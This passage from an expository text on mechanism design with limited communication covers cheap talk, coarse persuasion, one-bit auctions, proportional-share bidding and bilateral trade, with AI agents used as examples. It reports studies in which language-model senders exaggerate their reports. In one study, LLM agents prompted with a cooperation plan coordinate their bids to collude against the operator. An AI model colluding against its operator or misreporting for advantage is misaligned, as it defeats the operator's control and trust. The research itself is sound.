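The lottery deters exaggeration in the first step. Suppose an agent needs 9 minutes but wants 13.8. If it answers honestly, it gets 4.8, which is 9 minutes less than it wants. If it claims to need more than 9.6, it will probably get 17.4, which is 3.6 minutes more than it wants. It would lie if that outcome were certain, but there is also about a 20% chance that it gets 34.8, which is 21 minutes more than it wants. Because losses grow with the square of the error, this risk outweighs the likely gain, so the agent answers honestly.

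The expected error is again 0.0245, the same as with the best level of noise. Apart from the random numbers, the agent sends at most two yes-or-no answers. At this bias, the operator still does better with two rounds and this tiny vocabulary than with one message from an unlimited vocabulary.

The two sides must also treat step 4 as final, even though the agent can write more after an unlucky draw. The arrangement holds only if both sides expect any further message to carry no information, and nothing guarantees that language-model agents will share that expectation.

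In 2003, Robert Aumann and Sergiu Hart fully described what many rounds of free talk can achieve when the number of possible states is finite. These conversations combine the same two kinds of step, in which either the informed side reveals something or both sides draw a joint lottery. Blume and colleagues point out that the results don't carry over to Sobel and Crawford's model, where the state can be any number in a range.

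### If the sender can commit to a reporting rule

All of these senders choose their message after they learn the state. In what economists call Bayesian persuasion, the sender instead publicly fixes its reporting rule beforehand and can't depart from it. An agent whose reporting code the receiver can inspect would come close to this. The receiver can then trust that the sender will follow the rule, though the sender designs the rule in its own interest.

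*Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2026) works out what such a sender can achieve with only k messages. Each message leaves the receiver with one set of beliefs, so the sender can produce at most k different sets. The average of these beliefs, weighted by how often each message occurs, must equal what the receiver believed at the start.

Suppose an adviser agent recommends suppliers to a buyer. Exactly one of five suppliers suits the buyer, with chances of 40%, 20%, 15%, 15% and 10%. The buyer leaves its current supplier only if it is at least 80% sure of the new one, and the adviser earns the same fee for any switch. Applied to this case, Aybas and Turkel's solution gives the following rules:

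- With two messages, the adviser can say "supplier 1" or "stay". It names supplier 1 in all the cases where that supplier is right (40%) and in a further 10% where it isn't. The recommendation is then right 80% of the time, just enough for the buyer to act on it, and the adviser earns its fee in half of all cases.
- A third message lets it also name supplier 2, in 25% of cases, which brings the total to 75%.
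- With four messages, it drops "stay" and always names one of the four likeliest suppliers. Each recommendation is right 90% of the time, and the buyer always switches.
- A fifth message adds nothing to the fee.

Aybas and Turkel's general bound is that adding one message to a vocabulary of k messages raises the most the sender can get by at most a fraction 2/(k − 1). This limit is 200% for the third message, 50% for the sixth and 10% for the 22nd. Many real vocabularies are about this size. They cite a 1998 survey in which the fifty largest US banks rated loans on scales ranging from two grades to the low twenties.

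In the supplier example, a tighter cap on the number of messages doesn't make the advice more honest. With two or three messages, one recommendation in five is deliberately wrong. The buyer then does no better than if it had ignored the adviser, because a recommendation that is right 80% of the time leaves it indifferent between switching suppliers and staying. The buyer gains only when a fourth message is allowed.

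### How language-model advisers use free messages

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) compared language models' messages with the partition that Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. Each model received the state to six decimal places, the bias and both sides' payoffs. It then had to send one short message without explanation, and could write anything in it. The prompt was neutral, told the model to maximise its own payoff, or stressed honesty. The eight models included four that reason step by step (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) and four older ones that do not. They sent 39,569 messages, including those from later variants of the prompt.

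The receiver was a statistical procedure that had learned from other messages which states tend to go with which message. The experimenters measured how much each message revealed about the state, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (which twentieth of the range the state was in). The averages below leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the format rules in 16.4% of its messages.

| Bias | Usable messages | Information in the best equilibrium | Information the models sent |
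|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the theory allows. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that human subjects in earlier laboratory work also tend to reveal more than the equilibrium predicts. The models' messages became only slightly less informative as the bias grew, and it made almost no difference whether the prompt stressed payoff or honesty.

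Most messages were bare numbers, and the models typically added the bias to the state. With a state of 0.30 and a bias of 0.08, a model would write "0.38", which misreports the state but is exactly the action the sender wants. The receiver learned to subtract the bias, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing.

The reasoning models could produce the equilibrium when the prompt told them how many cells it has. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct cell in 84% to 99% of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%. The four older models almost never did. The reasoning models may have remembered a textbook formula instead of working out the equilibrium. In a further test with an impossible number of cells, only Gemini 3.5 Flash went back to the true partition with any regularity, in 9% to 35% of its messages.

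Differences in message format initially distorted the measurement. With the hint, a model might write "Interval 7", "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" or a plain number, and the original software took the first number in each message. It therefore scored GPT-5.5 as nearly uninformative at a bias of 0.01, although the model had stated the seven-cell partition to six decimals in 80% of its messages. The experimenters corrected this by decoding each format separately and checking the stated intervals directly against the theory. An experiment that compares free text with a restricted format could easily make the same mistake and attribute an effect of the decoder to the vocabulary cap.

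Vagueness only adds error against a receiver that has already learned the sender's habits, and the hint raised the models' own losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The results therefore don't show that language models are honest when vagueness would benefit them. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge this and name a setting where vagueness benefits the sender as the next experiment to run.

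They also did not test a vocabulary cap, but the error it would add with this kind of sender is easy to calculate. If a sender always adds a bias of 0.08 and the receiver has learned to subtract it, the receiver's error is zero when the sender can report any number. If the sender can say only "above half" or "below half" and still adds the bias first, it says "above" whenever the state exceeds 0.42, and the receiver's error is at least 0.022. A receiver that takes every message literally also does worse under the cap. Its error rises from about 0.006 to 0.024, so the cap adds nearly three times as much error as the exaggeration alone caused.

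## Sharing a resource with bids of one bit or one number

Exaggerating can cost an agent money in an auction, whereas the sender in the models of free talk could exaggerate without penalty. With the right payments, two agents can compete for a resource by each honestly answering one yes-or-no question, with almost no loss of efficiency.

### One yes or no from each bidder

Blumrosen and colleagues found the best auction for a single item when each bidder can send only one of k possible messages. In their simplest case, two bidders each send one bit at the same time, and each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If 1 stands for 100 credits, agents A and B from the earlier example value the processor hour at 0.8 and 0.6.

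The operator asks A whether it values the hour at more than 1/3, and asks B whether it values the hour at more than 2/3. A gets the hour if A says yes and B says no. Otherwise, B gets it.

| A says | B says | Probability | Winner | Winner pays | Winner's average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 2/9 | B | 0 | 1/3 |
| no | yes | 1/9 | B | 0 | 5/6 |
| yes | no | 4/9 | A | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| yes | yes | 2/9 | B | 2/3 | 5/6 |

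Weighting the last column by the probabilities gives an expected value of 35/54, or about 0.648. The best attainable value is 2/3, or 36/54, so the one-bit auction achieves about 97% of it, compared with 75% for random assignment. Blumrosen and colleagues proved that no other auction in which bidders simultaneously send one bit each does better, even if the bidders follow instructions rather than their own interests.

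If A values the hour at 0.8 and B values it at 0.6, A says yes, B says no, and A gets the hour for 0.33. If B valued it at 0.7, both would say yes and B would get the hour, although it is worth 0.1 more to A.

A's answer affects the allocation only when B says no. If B's threshold is y, B's value averages y/2 when B says no, so A should get the hour if its own value is above y/2. B's answer affects the allocation only when A says yes. If A's threshold is x, A's value averages (1 + x)/2 when A says yes, so B should get the hour if its own value is above (1 + x)/2. The thresholds therefore satisfy x = y/2 and y = (1 + x)/2, and the only solution is x = 1/3 and y = 2/3.

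### Why identical bidders face different questions

In the best auction that treats A and B alike, each reports whether the hour is worth more than 1/2 to it, and a coin toss breaks ties. This might seem fairer, since nothing distinguishes A from B before the auction, but its expected value is only 0.625, a loss of 6.25%.

The loss is larger when both bidders face the same question because they tie half the time, and each is then equally likely to have the higher value. With thresholds of 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, B wins ties because its value is higher on average. If both say yes, B's value averages 5/6 and A's averages 2/3. If both say no, the averages are 1/3 for B and 1/6 for A.

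This arrangement favours B, whose expected gain after payment is about 0.20, compared with 0.15 for A. If the agents compete every hour, the operator can even this out by swapping their roles on a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on their answers.

### What makes the answers honest

If B says yes, A loses no matter what it says. If B says no, A can get the hour for 1/3 by saying yes, which benefits A exactly when it values the hour at more than 1/3. So answering honestly is best for A whatever B does.

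B's position is similar. If A says no, B gets the hour free whatever B says. If A says yes, B can get the hour for 2/3 by saying yes, which benefits B only if it values the hour at more than 2/3. So honesty is a dominant strategy for both agents, though this doesn't show that language models will recognise it.

The agents answer honestly because of the payments, not the one-bit cap. Without the payments, both would say yes whatever their values, just as both claimed the maximum when the hour was free. B would then always get the hour, and the expected value would fall to 0.5.

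The wrong payments also reduce the value the auction achieves. Suppose B has to pay 2/3 whenever it says yes and wins, even if A said no. An agent B with a value of 0.9 gains 0.23 by saying yes. If it says no, it gets the hour free whenever A also says no, which happens a third of the time, for an expected gain of 0.30, so it falsely says no. Saying no is better for B at every value below 1, so B never says yes. The expected value drops to 0.611, a loss of 8.3%, although each agent still sends one bit and the operator applies the same allocation rule.

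Under the payments that work, the winner pays the smallest value at which it would still have won. The second-price auction uses the same rule with unlimited messages. Blumrosen and colleagues show that the rule works for any one-round auction in which a higher message never reduces the sender's chance of winning. In a one-round auction, the operator can calculate the payments from the messages it already has, whereas protocols with several rounds may need extra bits for this.

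A cap can still have advantages unrelated to honesty. Blumrosen and colleagues mention auctions for routing a single internet packet, where a bid should take up only a bit or two. They also note that bidders are often reluctant to reveal their exact values, and a bidder that answers one yes-or-no question reveals only whether its value is above or below a threshold.

### How fast the loss falls

With k possible messages, each bidder reports which of k intervals contains its value. The higher report wins, and ties go to B. The best thresholds alternate between A and B. For four messages, A's thresholds are 1/7, 3/7 and 5/7, and B's are 2/7, 4/7 and 6/7.

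Together, the two sets of thresholds divide the range into 2k − 1 equal slots. If the two values fall into different slots, the higher value always wins. The auction can go wrong only if both fall into the same slot, which happens with probability 1/(2k − 1). In that case, the winner's value is on average halfway along the slot, while the higher of the two values is on average two thirds of the way along. The auction loses the difference, which is one sixth of the slot's length. The expected loss is therefore

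1/(2k − 1) × 1/(6(2k − 1)) = 1/(6(2k − 1)²).

If both bidders use the same k equal intervals, the corresponding loss is 1/(6k²). The table gives both losses as shares of the attainable 2/3.

| Bits per bidder | Messages | Loss with interleaved thresholds | Loss with shared thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.51% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11% | 0.39% |

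An auction can keep the loss to order 1/k² for any distribution of values and any fixed number of bidders, as long as the values are independent. The proof sets the thresholds so that each bidder sends any one message with a probability of order 1/k. A mistake requires a tie for the highest message, which also has a probability of order 1/k. The loss from a mistake is at most the width of one interval, which is of order 1/k on average, so multiplying the two gives a loss of order 1/k². For evenly spread values, no auction can improve on this order.

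These small losses depend on the operator knowing how the values are distributed. Suppose the operator sets thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3, but every value lies between 0 and 1/3. Both agents then honestly answer no every time, so their answers carry no information. B always gets the hour, and the loss is 25%.

An operator that knows only the range can space the thresholds evenly. The loss is then at most 1/k for any distribution. Blumrosen and colleagues show that no auction designed without knowing the distribution can guarantee a loss of a smaller order. On a scale of 100 credits, 100 messages (about 7 bits) keep the expected loss to one credit or less. A second-price auction with full reports needs no such knowledge.

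When many bidders each send one bit, the best auction gives every bidder a different threshold. For evenly spread values, its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of bidders n grows. With a shared threshold, the loss shrinks more slowly, in proportion to log(n)/n.

A seller that wants to maximize revenue instead of total value loses somewhat more from the cap. With two bidders and one bit each, its best plan is to offer B the hour at 5/8, offer it to A at 1/2 if B refuses, and keep it if both refuse. This earns 0.391 on average, about 6% less than the 0.417 from the best auction with full reports.

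### Letting one bidder hear the other

An extra round can raise efficiency slightly. In another example from Blumrosen and colleagues, A first says whether its value is above 1/2. B hears the answer and says whether its value is above 1/4 (if A said no) or 3/4 (if A said yes). B gets the hour if it says yes, and A gets it otherwise. These thresholds give an expected value of 21/32, or 0.656, although the figure in the paper is 0.653. The best simultaneous auction that also uses two bits reaches 0.648.

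However, A's honest answer is now best only if B also behaves as expected, so it is an equilibrium strategy but not a dominant one. If A wins, it pays 1/3 after saying yes and nothing after saying no. If A expected B to say no regardless, A would say no as well and get the hour free.

### Design when full reports are impossible

In these auctions, the operator only has to pick a winner. Mookherjee and Tsumagari study a harder problem, in which a principal buys inputs from two agents and has to coordinate how much each supplies. Each agent knows only its own cost per unit, and a deadline limits how much they can tell the principal or each other.

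Their main result separates the incentive problem from the communication problem. To get honest reports, the principal has to pay low-cost agents more than their costs, since they could otherwise claim to be expensive. The principal can include this expense in advance by replacing each cost θ with a "virtual cost":

θ + F(θ)/f(θ),

where F(θ) is the probability that the cost is θ or lower and f(θ) is the probability density at θ. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the virtual cost is 2θ, so an agent with a cost of 0.3 counts as costing 0.6. Buying another unit from this agent makes it more tempting for cheaper agents to claim a cost of 0.3, and the principal has to pay them more to prevent this.

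The principal can then look for the protocol and outputs that give the highest profit at virtual costs, as if every agent followed instructions. As in the one-bit auction, suitable payments make it worthwhile for agents to follow instructions and report honestly, and the limit on communication determines how well informed the decisions are. The result assumes that costs are independent and satisfy a standard condition on their distribution, that the principal keeps to its announced rule, that agents don't collude and that messages arrive intact.

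*Mechanism Design with Communication Constraints* (Mookherjee and Tsumagari, 2012) uses an example to show how the order of messages affects efficiency. Two agents jointly produce 0, 1 or 2 units, worth 0, 38 or 50 to the principal. Agent 1's cost per unit is 0 or 10, with equal chances. Agent 2's is 0, 30 or 100, with chances of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Each can send only one bit, so agent 2 can't report its cost exactly. If both costs were known, the best outputs would yield an average of 12 after costs.

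If the agents report at the same moment, agent 2 does best to say whether its cost is 0, and the average yield is 10. If agent 2 hears agent 1's report first, it can adapt its answer:

- When agent 1's cost is 0, agent 2 says whether its own cost is below 100.
- When agent 1's cost is 10, agent 2 says whether its own cost is 0.

The average yield rises to 10.5, so the loss falls from about 17% to 12.5% with the same two bits.

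This example ignores incentives, but extra rounds can create new ways to cheat. An agent that hears other reports before it answers again can give a combination of answers that no honest agent would give. Mookherjee and Tsumagari prove that payments can still deter this when each agent has a single private cost and a single output, if the outputs meet conditions that any honest protocol must meet. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, though not necessarily a dominant strategy.

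If time is scarce, agents should each send one bit simultaneously in each of many rounds. If the total number of bits is scarce, they should report one at a time, so that each can adapt to everything sent before.

Mookherjee and Tsumagari also prove that, in their setting, letting the agents choose their own outputs is always strictly better than setting targets centrally. If the principal announces a payment for each level of output, an agent can use its exact knowledge of its cost to decide how much to produce.

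### One number for a divisible resource

The operator could also divide the processor hour between the agents. What an agent gains from a few more minutes may then depend on how many it already has, so a single value no longer describes its preferences. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price auction to such cases by charging each agent for the loss its presence causes the others. But *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026) points out that each agent would have to report its value for every possible share, which takes infinitely many numbers.

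In Frank Kelly's 1997 mechanism, each agent submits only one number, its bid. The agent pays its bid and receives a proportional share of the resource. If A bids 20 credits and B bids 10 for shares of an hour, A gets 40 minutes and B gets 20.

If agents ignore their own effect on the price, this division maximises total value. The price of the whole hour is the sum of the bids, and each agent buys time until one more minute is worth no more to it than the price of a minute. Since all agents face the same price, moving minutes between them could not raise the total value.

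A strategic agent takes into account that a higher bid raises the price of all its minutes. Suppose it bids w, the others bid W in total, and its share is d = w/(w + W). It chooses w to maximise U(d) − w, where U(d) is the value of its share. Setting the derivative to zero gives

U′(d) × (1 − d) = w + W.

The right-hand side is the price. The agent therefore bids as if the value of extra time to it were reduced by a fraction equal to its share. Agents with large shares understate this value the most, so the agents that value the resource most get too little of it.

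Suppose a full hour is worth 80 credits to A and 60 to B, and each agent values all of its minutes equally. The best division gives A the whole hour. In equilibrium, A bids 19.6 credits and gets 34 minutes, while B bids 14.7 and gets 26. The total value is 71.4 credits, 10.7% less than the 80 credits from the best division.

Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, proved that the efficiency loss is at most 25% for two or more strategic agents. The guarantee requires that more of the resource is always worth more to an agent, that each extra unit adds no more value than the one before, and that having none is worth at least zero.

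The proof first shows that the worst case occurs when each agent's value is proportional to its share. Let the whole resource be worth 1 to the agent that values it most, and let that agent's equilibrium share be d. The price is then 1 − d. The total value is lowest when very many small agents divide the rest. Each of them has almost no effect on the price, so it hardly shades, and the whole resource must be worth about 1 − d to it. The total value is d from the large agent and (1 − d) × (1 − d) from the small ones:

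d + (1 − d)².

This is smallest at d = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The best attainable total is 1, so the loss is 25%.

Unlike the threshold auctions, Kelly's mechanism gives this guarantee even if nobody knows how the values are distributed. Johari and Tsitsiklis extended it to networks in which agents bid separately for each link. The guarantee weakens if the operator can also vary the total supply at a rising cost. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply* (Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2005) found a maximum loss of about 34% in that case.

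All the efficiency lost at equilibrium in Kelly's mechanism comes from agents shading their bids, which means bidding as if they valued the resource less than they do. Agents can shade just as effectively with a single number as with a long message.

### Kelly's mechanism with language-model agents

The guarantee applies to a single round in equilibrium, but software agents would often bid repeatedly. According to *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (2026), only a few studies have examined repeated bidding in this mechanism, and they assume that each bidder's value is proportional to its share.

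Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested it with agents running on Google's Gemini Pro. Each agent ran in a separate session and submitted one bid per round, with no other way to communicate. When the prompt told agents to maximise their gain in the current round only, their bids settled at the equilibrium. When agents were told to maximise their gain over several rounds, they changed their bids slowly, and the outcome depended on where the bids started.

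A further prompt included an explanation that if all agents lowered their bids by the same factor, they would keep their shares and pay less. It also included advice to signal cooperation with a low bid and to punish opponents that exploited the low bid. In one game with two agents and equilibrium bids of 0.5 each, agent 1 dropped to 0.1 and agent 2 to 0.2. Agent 1 then reasoned that it should stay at 0.1 so that its opponent would lower its bid too. In three successive trials of ten rounds, the agents moved towards the outcome with the highest joint payoff.

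Yao and colleagues describe this outcome as the maximum of social welfare, but their total leaves out the operator's revenue. The bids and payoffs they report imply that the whole resource was worth 2 to each agent, so any division of it was worth 2 in total. At the equilibrium, each agent gained 0.5 and the operator collected 1. With bids of 0.1, each agent would gain 0.9 and the operator would collect 0.2. The efficiency loss is zero in both cases, and lower bids only move money from the operator to the agents. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the 75% guarantee, but it shows that agents limited to one number per round can use that number to coordinate against the operator, at least when their prompt gives them the plan.

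The cooperation also depended on what the agents could see. When groups of agents saw only the sum of all bids, they behaved erratically and did not reach the cooperative outcome, even though in theory an agent needs only the sum to work out its best reply. The paper reports this result without figures and mainly for one model, but it suggests that an operator might make such collusion harder by publishing only the total.

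Yao and colleagues also varied the gap between the agents' valuations. Agents with similar valuations still acted alike, while agents with very different ones switched abruptly to selfish best replies. Acting alike can waste value in Kelly's mechanism. If A and B submitted equal bids for an hour worth 80 credits to A and 60 to B, each would get 30 minutes, for a total value of 70 credits. That is 12.5% less than if A got the whole hour, a slightly larger loss than the 10.7% in the strategic equilibrium.

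## Buyer and seller: a yes or no against an offered price

In those auctions and divisions, neither agent owned the processor hour beforehand. Suppose instead that one agent has already booked it and another wants to buy it. Either can walk away, so both must expect to do at least as well by taking part as by refusing. This requirement reduces efficiency more than a one-bit cap does.

Let c be the seller's cost, which is what the hour is worth to it if unsold, and let v be the buyer's value. Each agent knows only its own figure and considers every figure from 0 to 1 equally likely for the other, where 1 stands for 100 credits. A trade at any price creates a total gain of v − c, so it is worth making whenever v exceeds c. That happens half the time, and v − c then averages 1/3, so the largest possible gain, averaged over all cases, is 1/6.

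### One bit each

The operator announces a price of 1/2, and each agent says yes or no. If both say yes, the buyer gets the hour at that price. An honest seller says yes if its cost is below 1/2, and an honest buyer does if its value is above 1/2. As in the one-bit auction, an agent's answer affects whether it trades but not the price, so honesty is a dominant strategy for both.

Both agents say yes in a quarter of all cases. The buyer's value then averages 3/4 and the seller's cost 1/4, for an average gain of 1/2. The expected gain is therefore 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, or 75% of the possible 1/6. The protocol misses worthwhile trades when the value and the cost lie on the same side of the price. If v is 0.45 and c is 0.05, the buyer honestly refuses to pay 0.5, and the agents lose a gain of 0.4.

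Longer messages could not recover these trades while keeping honesty a dominant strategy. Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, showed that posted prices, which both sides can only accept or refuse, are essentially the only mechanisms that give each trader a dominant strategy. Dobzinski and Shaulker (2026), in *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade*, give a short argument for this. If the seller's report could change the sale price while the buyer's report stayed fixed, the seller would report whatever figure brought the highest price. The price therefore can't depend on the seller's report, and by the same argument the buyer's payment can't depend on the buyer's report. Since the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives, the price depends on neither report.

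Once the price is fixed, the reports can decide only whether to trade, so one bit from each agent is enough. The argument requires the buyer to pay exactly what the seller receives. *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade* (Schwartz and Wen, 2018) describes a mechanism in which the buyer may pay more than the seller receives, and which yields larger gains than any posted price.

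### One number each

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, let both sides submit sealed offers. In the version used here, the buyer sends a bid b and the seller sends an asking price s, and they trade at the midpoint if b is at least s. If both sent their true values, every worthwhile trade would happen.

But each side gains by shading its bid or ask, as in the piano sale. Against an honest seller, a buyer with a value of 0.8 raises its expected gain from 0.16 to 0.21 by bidding 0.53 instead of 0.8.

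To find an equilibrium, suppose that the seller's asking prices are evenly spread upwards from a lowest price L. A bid of b then succeeds with a probability proportional to b − L. The asking prices below b average (b + L)/2, so the buyer pays (3b + L)/4 on average. The buyer therefore chooses b to maximise

(v − (3b + L)/4) × (b − L).

Setting the derivative to zero gives b = 2v/3 + L/3. By the same argument, if bids are evenly spread up to a highest bid H, the seller's best asking price is s = 2c/3 + H/3.

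These two rules have to agree with each other. The lowest asking price comes from a seller with no cost, so L = H/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with a value of 1, so H = 2/3 + L/3. The only solution is L = 1/4 and H = 3/4, which gives

b = 2v/3 + 1/12 and s = 2c/3 + 1/4.

A buyer with a value of 0.8 bids 0.62, and a seller with a cost of 0.2 asks 0.38. Both shade, and they trade at 0.50. (Buyers with values below 1/4 and sellers with costs above 3/4 never trade in this equilibrium, so their exact offers don't matter.)

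The bid reaches the asking price only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. This happens with probability (3/4)²/2 = 9/32, and the average gain when it does is 1/4 + (3/4)/3 = 1/2. The expected gain is therefore 9/64, about 84% of the maximum possible gain of 1/6.

The midpoint auction and the fixed price miss different trades. With v at 0.45 and c at 0.05, the buyer bids 0.38, the seller asks 0.28, and they trade at 0.33, but a fixed price of 1/2 would have blocked the deal because it is above v. With v at 0.6 and c at 0.4, both would accept a price of 1/2, but in the auction shading leads the buyer to bid 0.48 and the seller to ask 0.52, so the deal fails.

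Reporting a number to the nearest credit takes each agent about 7 bits, six more than a yes or no. The extra bits raise the gains by nine percentage points, but the agents no longer have a dominant strategy.

### A limit on protocols of any size

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no protocol can secure all the gains from trade in any equilibrium under these conditions:

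- The value and the cost are independent, each can fall anywhere within a range, and the two ranges overlap.
- The agents are risk neutral, and what the item is worth to them doesn't depend on how much money they have.
- Each agent, knowing its own figure, expects to do at least as well as without trade.
- No outsider adds money.

The revelation principle implies that it is enough to consider protocols in which honest reporting is an equilibrium, so the theorem also covers free-text messages of any length, exchanged over any number of rounds.

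The proof compares the gains the agents must expect with the gains their trades create. Suppose a protocol brought about every trade with v above c. A buyer with value v would then trade with probability v. A buyer with a slightly higher value, v + ε, could pose as this one and get the same trades for the same payments, with each trade worth ε more to it. It must therefore expect to gain at least ε × v more than that buyer. Added up from a value of zero, these differences mean that a buyer with value v must expect to gain at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. Sellers must also gain at least 1/6 on average, because a low-cost seller can pose as a high-cost one. The agents must therefore gain at least 1/3 on average between them, but their trades create only 1/6.

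If an outsider covered the difference, the buyer could pay the seller's reported cost and the seller could receive the buyer's reported value whenever v exceeds c. Neither agent's report would affect its own payment, so honesty would be dominant, as in the second-price auction. But the outsider would have to pay v − c on every trade, which is the entire gain from trade, or 1/6 on average.

The same accounting also constrains protocols that make fewer trades. In this example, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that completed trades must have an average gain of at least 1/2. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average would be only 1/3. Dropping the trades with the smallest gains raises the average with the least loss of total gain, and dropping all those below 1/4 brings the average to exactly 1/2. The midpoint auction does this in its linear equilibrium, so no unsubsidised protocol can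 have an expected gain above its 9/64. Trades at a fixed price of 1/2 also gain 1/2 on average, but fewer take place.

| Protocol | Each agent sends | Trade happens if | Chance of trade | Expected gain | Share of 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 1 bit | c < 1/2 < v | 25% | 0.125 | 75% |
| Midpoint auction, linear equilibrium | 1 number | v − c > 1/4 | 28% | 0.141 | 84% |
| Outsider pays v − c | 1 number | v > c | 50% | 0.167 | 100% |

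The one-bit cap thus loses a ninth of what the best unsubsidised protocol could achieve. This loss is smaller than the one caused by the agents' right to walk away. If we count the hour's value to whichever agent ends up with it, the best attainable total is 2/3, as in the auctions. On that measure, the fixed price loses 6.3% and the midpoint auction 3.9%, compared with 2.8% for the best one-bit auction. That auction could do better because no agent had to be persuaded to give up something it owned, and the operator could keep the payments.

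Efficient trade can be possible when the theorem's conditions don't hold. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the cost is either 1 or 4 and the value either 0 or 3, with equal chances. A fixed price of 2 then secures every gain from trade, with one bit from each side. A fixed price also works when the ranges of cost and value don't overlap, as in the haggling over rice, where $2.10 would always have been acceptable to both models. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that how much an agent values the item doesn't depend on how much money it has. They found that efficient trade is possible if preferences don't respond too strongly to private information.

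More rounds of bargaining don't get around the limit. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, points to earlier work in which bargainers who keep talking eventually make every worthwhile trade. Delay makes those trades worth less to them, so they still gain no more than the theorem allows. A larger market helps more, because the loss per trader shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

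### What the agents expect of each other

The 84% also depends on the agents settling on the linear equilibrium. There are other equilibria, where again neither side can gain by changing its offers. In one, buyers bid 1/2 if their value is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise, while sellers ask 1/2 if their cost is below 1/2 and 1 otherwise. This yields the same 75% as the fixed price. In another, buyers always bid 0 and sellers always ask 1, so no trade ever happens.

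*Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria for evenly spread values, with efficiency ranging from the theorem's limit down to zero. Evenly spread values are a favourable case. *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) shows that, for most other beliefs about the values, the equilibria of auctions like this one are less efficient than the best possible mechanism.

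People seem to find the linear equilibrium, or something close to it. In the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, subjects captured a large part of the gains from trade and behaved broadly as the equilibrium formulas predict. Behavior in the two experiments of *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) also agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's solution, but each trader had 50 rounds of bargaining.

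Agents that meet a protocol for the first time may not reason as far as equilibrium. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) replaces equilibrium with a level-k model, which often better predicts how people play a game the first time. A level-1 trader assumes the other side's offers are random, and a level-2 trader assumes the other side is level 1.

In the formulas above, a level-1 buyer expects asking prices from 0 to 1, so it sets L to 0 and bids 2v/3. A level-1 seller sets H to 1 and asks 2c/3 + 1/3. Two such agents trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/2, and they realise 50% of the possible gains. Two level-2 agents expect aggressive offers, shade their own offers less in response, and realise about 92%. Level-2 agents can exceed the theorem's limit because each is wrong about the other, which can't happen in equilibrium.

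With a fixed price, saying yes to an acceptable price and no to any other is best at every level of reasoning above zero.

### If the operator picks the wrong price

The fixed price moves the burden from the agents to the operator, which has to know roughly where values and costs lie. Suppose it sets the price at 0.8. Sellers accept 80% of the time but buyers only 20%, so both accept in 16% of cases. The average gain per trade is still 1/2, but the expected gain falls to 0.08, or 48% of the maximum. A buyer that values the hour at 0.7 can't buy it even from a seller with no use for it. The one-bit protocol then does worse than two level-1 agents in the midpoint auction, even though every answer is honest.

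The operator could lower the price after many refusals. But a buyer that expects to return would then have reason to refuse prices it could accept, so honesty would no longer be a dominant strategy.

Rough knowledge of the buyer's values and the seller's costs can be enough to set a good price. McAfee proved that a fixed price secures a share of the possible gains at least as large as the smaller of the two acceptance rates. At a price of 0.8, this guarantees 20%, while the actual share is 48%. If the buyer's median value is above the seller's median cost, any price between the medians secures at least half. Without such a condition, there is no general guarantee. Dobzinski and Shaulker note that for any given share, there are distributions of values and costs under which every fixed price secures less than that.

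Alternatively, the buyer can name a price and the seller can accept or refuse it. The buyer sends one number and the seller one bit, and only the seller has a dominant strategy. If values and costs are evenly spread, the buyer's best offer is half its value. The expected total gain is 1/8, the same as with a fixed price of 1/2, but the buyer gets two thirds of it instead of half. The operator no longer needs to know anything about values or costs, but the buyer needs a good idea of the seller's likely cost.

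Buyers sometimes offer too little and lose worthwhile trades, so Dobzinski and Shaulker add a minimum offer. They measure the total value of the outcome, including the item's worth to a seller that keeps it. With a well-chosen minimum, the protocol achieves at least 74.6% of the best attainable total for any independent distributions, whereas no fixed-price rule can guarantee more than 73.81%. The operator must know both distributions to choose that minimum. If it knows only the seller's, it can still guarantee 71%, compared with at most 50% for a single fixed price chosen without knowing the buyer's distribution.

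## The extra bits and rounds that honest reporting needs

In the one-bit auction and the fixed-price trade, the operator could decide who got the processor hour and what to charge from the agents' answers alone. Other protocols collect enough information to make the decision but too little to set the price. A cap on communication can therefore allow a good decision but rule out the payments that make agents report honestly.

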